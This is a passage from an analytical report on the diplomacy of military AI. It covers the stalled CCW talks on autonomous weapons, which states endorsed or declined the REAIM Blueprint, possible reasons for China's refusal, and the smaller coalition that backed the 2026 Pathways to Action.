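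They did not get it. The conference ended on 21 November, after an all-night session, with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that the talks will continue until 2028 without any commitment to binding rules. The mandate does not exclude a treaty, and a later CCW meeting could still adopt the result as a binding protocol, although any party could block that too.

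Russia's part in this outcome is well documented. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russian objections. The evidence against the United States is less specific. Activists quoted by the Associated Press accused it of helping to block stronger language, and the agency reported that the US wants fewer restrictions on developing such weapons. In September, however, the US delegation had asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings and discussed the work needed to develop an instrument.

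China's position was harder to classify. In 2018 China told the GGE that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could stop them once they had started, so few real systems would qualify. At the September 2026 meeting its delegate supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. This is compatible with a treaty but does not amount to a call for one.

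### Paragraph 19 and the choice of forum

The Blueprint overlaps with the CCW's work, and paragraph 19 presents REAIM's efforts as "complementary" to those in other forums. A government can therefore endorse the Blueprint without taking a side on a treaty, and the mild wording of paragraph 11 does not replace the stricter principle that the CCW's parties accepted in 2019.

Some governments worry that adding more forums will divide the work on autonomous weapons. At the September meeting, South Africa cautioned against moving the discussion out of the CCW, and India warned against "parallel mandates". South Korea, the host of the Seoul summit, said that fragmentation would undermine the work and called the GGE the most appropriate forum for LAWS. None of the three mentioned REAIM. South Korea evidently sees no contradiction between hosting a summit on military AI and leaving the rules on autonomous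 weapons to the GGE in Geneva.

Diplomats have limited time, and a foreign ministry with two or three arms control specialists cannot follow every process closely. Panama, citing the crowded disarmament calendar, proposed limiting the GGE to at most five days of meetings a year if it received another mandate only to discuss. Non-binding texts also put supporters of a treaty at a political disadvantage, because a government that opposes binding rules can cite its endorsement of the Blueprint as proof that it takes the problem seriously.

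However, there is little evidence that REAIM caused the failure in November. The GGE reached consensus on its elements two years after the Seoul summit. The proposal to negotiate then failed because the CCW requires unanimity, which gives Russia a veto whether or not other forums exist.

The main argument for a separate forum is that the CCW talks cover only part of military AI. Even a strong protocol on LAWS would leave out cyber operations and most targeting software, such as a planning tool that underestimates civilian deaths when a person gives the order to fire. No treaty on these uses is being negotiated, so without the Blueprint states would usually have only existing law, with no shared text on how to apply it.

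## Which states endorsed the Blueprint and which declined

South Korea said 61 states endorsed the Blueprint, a figure most news reports rounded to about 60. Lee reported for Reuters, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, that roughly 30 more governments sent a representative to Seoul but did not support the text. The total of about 91 governments is consistent with the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' statement that representatives of over 90 states joined the ministerial roundtable.

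Reuters' figure of about 30 is the best measure of refusals because it covers only governments that had someone at the summit. Several reports say that 96 countries attended, which would leave 35 refusals after subtracting the 61 that endorsed, but the 96 probably includes countries that sent no official. CISS (2024), a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing that brought experts to the summit, wrote of more than 2,000 participants from 96 "countries and regions", and many participants came from companies and universities. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives 96 attending, 61 endorsing and 30 declining, which leaves five countries unexplained.

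### Confirmed endorsers

The Korean ministry's announcement gives the total without naming the states. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), which reprints the Blueprint, names the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia among the 61. Reuters adds Ukraine, the Canadian foundation adds Canada, and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) adds France and Germany. South Korea and its other co-hosts, the Netherlands, Kenya and Singapore, also endorsed it.

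In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025, according to Harjani's commentary for RSIS. Malaysia had supported the 2023 Call to Action but not the Blueprint, while Brunei and the Philippines had done the reverse.

These reports confirm 14 of the 61 names. The total may have risen since the summit, because the Blueprint invites other states to join.

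### Refusals and absences

China, India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but declined to endorse the Blueprint. China had endorsed the earlier Call to Action. India and Israel are not on the Dutch government's list of its 57 endorsers, so their refusal in Seoul continued an existing position.

AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Russia was not invited to Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine, and DW and the Canadian foundation agree. Communications of the ACM's *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive* instead lists Russia with China and Israel among participating countries that refused to back the Blueprint. Russia might well have declined if invited, given its opposition to new rules on autonomous weapons, but its absence was not a refusal. About half of the UN's 193 members also sent no government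 representative, and their absence is not evidence of opposition either.

### What China said

China sent a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in its foreign ministry's arms control department. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that he urged all countries, especially major powers, to use military AI prudently, respect each other's security concerns and prevent an arms race. He also recommended risk assessments and training for personnel. The Blueprint contains similar ideas. Global Times, a state newspaper, complained that foreign media had "hyped" China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint, but neither denied nor explained it.

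China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded the day after the summit, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). The Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked for details of China's participation without mentioning the Blueprint. Mao replied that the delegation had presented five principles: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. She said that the principles were well recognised by other parties and that China would remain "open and constructive". Her answer did not mention the Blueprint, nuclear weapons or humanitarian law.

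China has therefore given no public reason for declining. Its policy papers are the best evidence of whether it objected to the legal clauses.

### China's papers on law and weapon reviews

China has supported applying IHL to autonomous weapons since at least 2016, when *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW* accepted that IHL should in principle govern them and cited the Geneva Conventions and both 1977 Additional Protocols. In the paper, China doubted that such weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants and said that they could not make proportionate decisions.

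The same paper said weapon reviews had a "positive role" but were inadequate for autonomous weapons, because they vary from state to state and their conclusions are not legally binding. At the time, China supported addressing this with a binding protocol modelled on the one that bans blinding lasers. The paper's criticism of national reviews is stronger than anything in the Blueprint and resembles the argument treaty supporters make today.

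China's support for a treaty has since been less steady. In *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) notes that China's April 2018 paper dropped the call for a protocol, although its delegation called for a ban on the weapons' use just days later. She suggests that China may have kept its position ambiguous so that it could develop such weapons while appearing to side with supporters of a ban. China's narrow definition of the weapons to prohibit is consistent with that explanation but does not establish the motive.

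The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is firmer than paragraph 11 of the Blueprint on the duty to check new weapons. It says that countries "need to ensure" that new weapons, and the way their forces fight with them, comply with IHL. It does not prescribe a review procedure, but a government could hardly ensure compliance without some kind of check.

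China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) leaves more to national discretion. For weapons that remain under human control, it proposes that each country choose measures suited to its national situation. It also supports exchanges through case studies and scenario workshops. Paragraph 11 is compatible with both positions.

In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), submitted to the UN seven months after the summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs restated China's support for IHL. It wrote that military AI should comply with IHL "and other applicable international laws" and that humans should always bear final responsibility. These points closely match paragraphs 7 and 9(c) of the Blueprint. The ministry also called for respect for human rights, so the mention of human rights law in paragraph 7 is not an obvious obstacle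 to China's endorsement.

Paragraph 9(e), which refers to measures on "human judgement and control", is the most likely source of a legal disagreement. China's 2016 paper had called "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" vague concepts that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. However, the 2021 and 2025 papers both say that weapon systems must be under human control, without strictly defining it. Neither the papers nor Mao's answer connects China's refusal to the clauses on humanitarian law or legal reviews.

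### The nuclear clause and other explanations

Many reports, including GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024), presented the refusal as a decision about nuclear weapons. AFP's headline did too, but the article gives no evidence that paragraph 5 caused the refusal, and it notes that the Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The timing gives the theory some support, because the nuclear clause was new in 2024 and China had endorsed an earlier text without it. But the Blueprint also added an explicit mention of IHL, legal reviews and other provisions, so the timing cannot show which addition mattered, if any did.

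In November 2024, about ten weeks after the summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Harjani cites their statement as a sign of growing consensus. The statement weakens the theory that China declined to endorse the Blueprint because of paragraph 5, but that paragraph covers more than the two leaders did. It calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which could include analyzing warning data before a leader decides anything. China could have accepted the leaders' formula and still found paragraph 5 too broad.

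The 2026 summit provides further evidence against the theory. Harjani and Liu (2026), in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, note that the Pathways to Action omits the need for human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use, yet China declined to endorse that text too. The nuclear clause may have contributed to China's decision in 2024, but removing it was not enough to regain China's endorsement.

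Analysts have suggested broader motives. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is wary of agreements it did not help to design and sees them as attempts to limit its military use of AI. The Canadian foundation reports that observers suspect something similar, and adds that China prefers UN-led frameworks to those it considers dominated by the West.

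China's papers support the view that it prefers to work through the UN. Its 2025 submission calls for the UN to fulfil "its due role" and for governance based on broad participation and extensive consensus. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons. But a general distrust of outside forums cannot explain why China endorsed the Call to Action, which came from the same summit series as the Blueprint. A better explanation, though still a guess like the others, is that China accepted a modest text from REAIM and became more cautious once the series began to produce detailed guidance. Officials in Seoul described the Blueprint as more action-oriented than its predecessor, which is consistent with this explanation.

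### Endorsement and membership of Additional Protocol I

A state's legal duties on weapon reviews depend mainly on whether it has joined Additional Protocol I, so its support for the Blueprint is a poor guide to them. The table compares Blueprint support with Protocol membership for some of the states whose positions in Seoul are known.

| | Endorsed the Blueprint | Attended and declined |
|---|---|---|
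| Party to Additional Protocol I | United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, Australia, Canada, Ukraine | China |
| Not a party | United States, Singapore | India, Israel |

China must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I whether or not it endorses paragraph 11 of the Blueprint. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and endorsing the paragraph did not legally oblige it to conduct such reviews. It could in principle end its national review policy without breaching either document. Singapore, which co-hosted the summit, is also not a party to the Protocol.

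The comparison does not show which governments review their weapons. The United States and Israel conduct reviews although neither has joined Additional Protocol I. The treaty requires China to conduct them, but that does not prove it does. For a state outside the Protocol, joining it would be a much larger legal step than endorsing the Blueprint.

### The smaller coalition of 2026

REAIM lost support at its third summit, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the Pathways to Action, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. Harjani and Liu counted 40 endorsing countries three weeks later. By July, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), and the United States and China were still not among them.

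| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 57 | 61 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| India and Israel | No | No | No |
| Ukraine and Kenya | No | Yes | Yes |

China supported at least one of the two earlier texts, although the Dawn report implies that it supported neither. The 2026 outcome document was the first from a REAIM summit that neither China nor the United States supported.

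Of the 57 governments on the Dutch list from 2023, 33 appear on the Spanish list from 2026 and 24 do not. Twelve others appear only in 2026, among them Austria, Ireland, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine. Of the eight Arab governments that endorsed the Call to Action, only Morocco also endorsed the Pathways to Action. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, are also missing from the 2026 list. Finland and Norway border Russia too and endorsed both texts, so reluctance to accept limits that Russia rejects may not fully explain the four absences.

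The United States supported the Blueprint but declined its successor after Donald Trump had replaced Biden as president. The Reuters report does not quote any American official on the reason. Delegates said that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu mention the war in Ukraine, disputes over the regulation of technology companies, and concern that the United States might annex Greenland. These tensions may explain hesitation among US allies better than they explain the American decision.

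Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, gave Reuters another explanation, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The clause on legal reviews did become more concrete, but it alone is unlikely to have deterred the United States, which could rely on the clause's reference to national procedures.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. The dilemma applies more to limits that could put a military at a disadvantage, such as slower deployment, than to paragraph 7 of the Blueprint, because most governments already accept that the law binds their armed forces.

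### The General Assembly and the summit in Kenya

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea, Resolution 79/239 in 2024 and Resolution 80/58 in 2025. Some observers blamed this parallel process for the weak support in A Coruña. Harjani and Liu reject that explanation because the same two countries lead both efforts. They see the resolutions as a way to reach states outside REAIM.

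China declined to endorse the Blueprint, but it put its support for international humanitarian law on record at the UN in a 2025 submission responding to Resolution 79/239. Resolution 80/58 later called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva.

States have been more divided over nuclear weapons at the UN. Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on Resolution 80/23 of 2025, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which had all endorsed paragraph 5 in Seoul. Other nuclear-armed states therefore share China's reluctance about rules on AI and nuclear weapons.

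When Harjani and Liu wrote in February 2026, REAIM had no host for a fourth summit, and they were unsure whether there would be one. Kenya has since agreed to host it in April 2027, which will make it the first REAIM summit in Africa (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*, The Star). Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said it would focus on practical implementation, including capacity-building and institutional readiness. Harjani and Liu had recommended a similar shift away from outcome documents.

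Kenya could also try to widen REAIM's support in Africa, which has been small and unstable. The four African states that endorsed the Call to Action were Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. Spain's 2026 list also includes four African states, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal, but only Morocco is on both lists.
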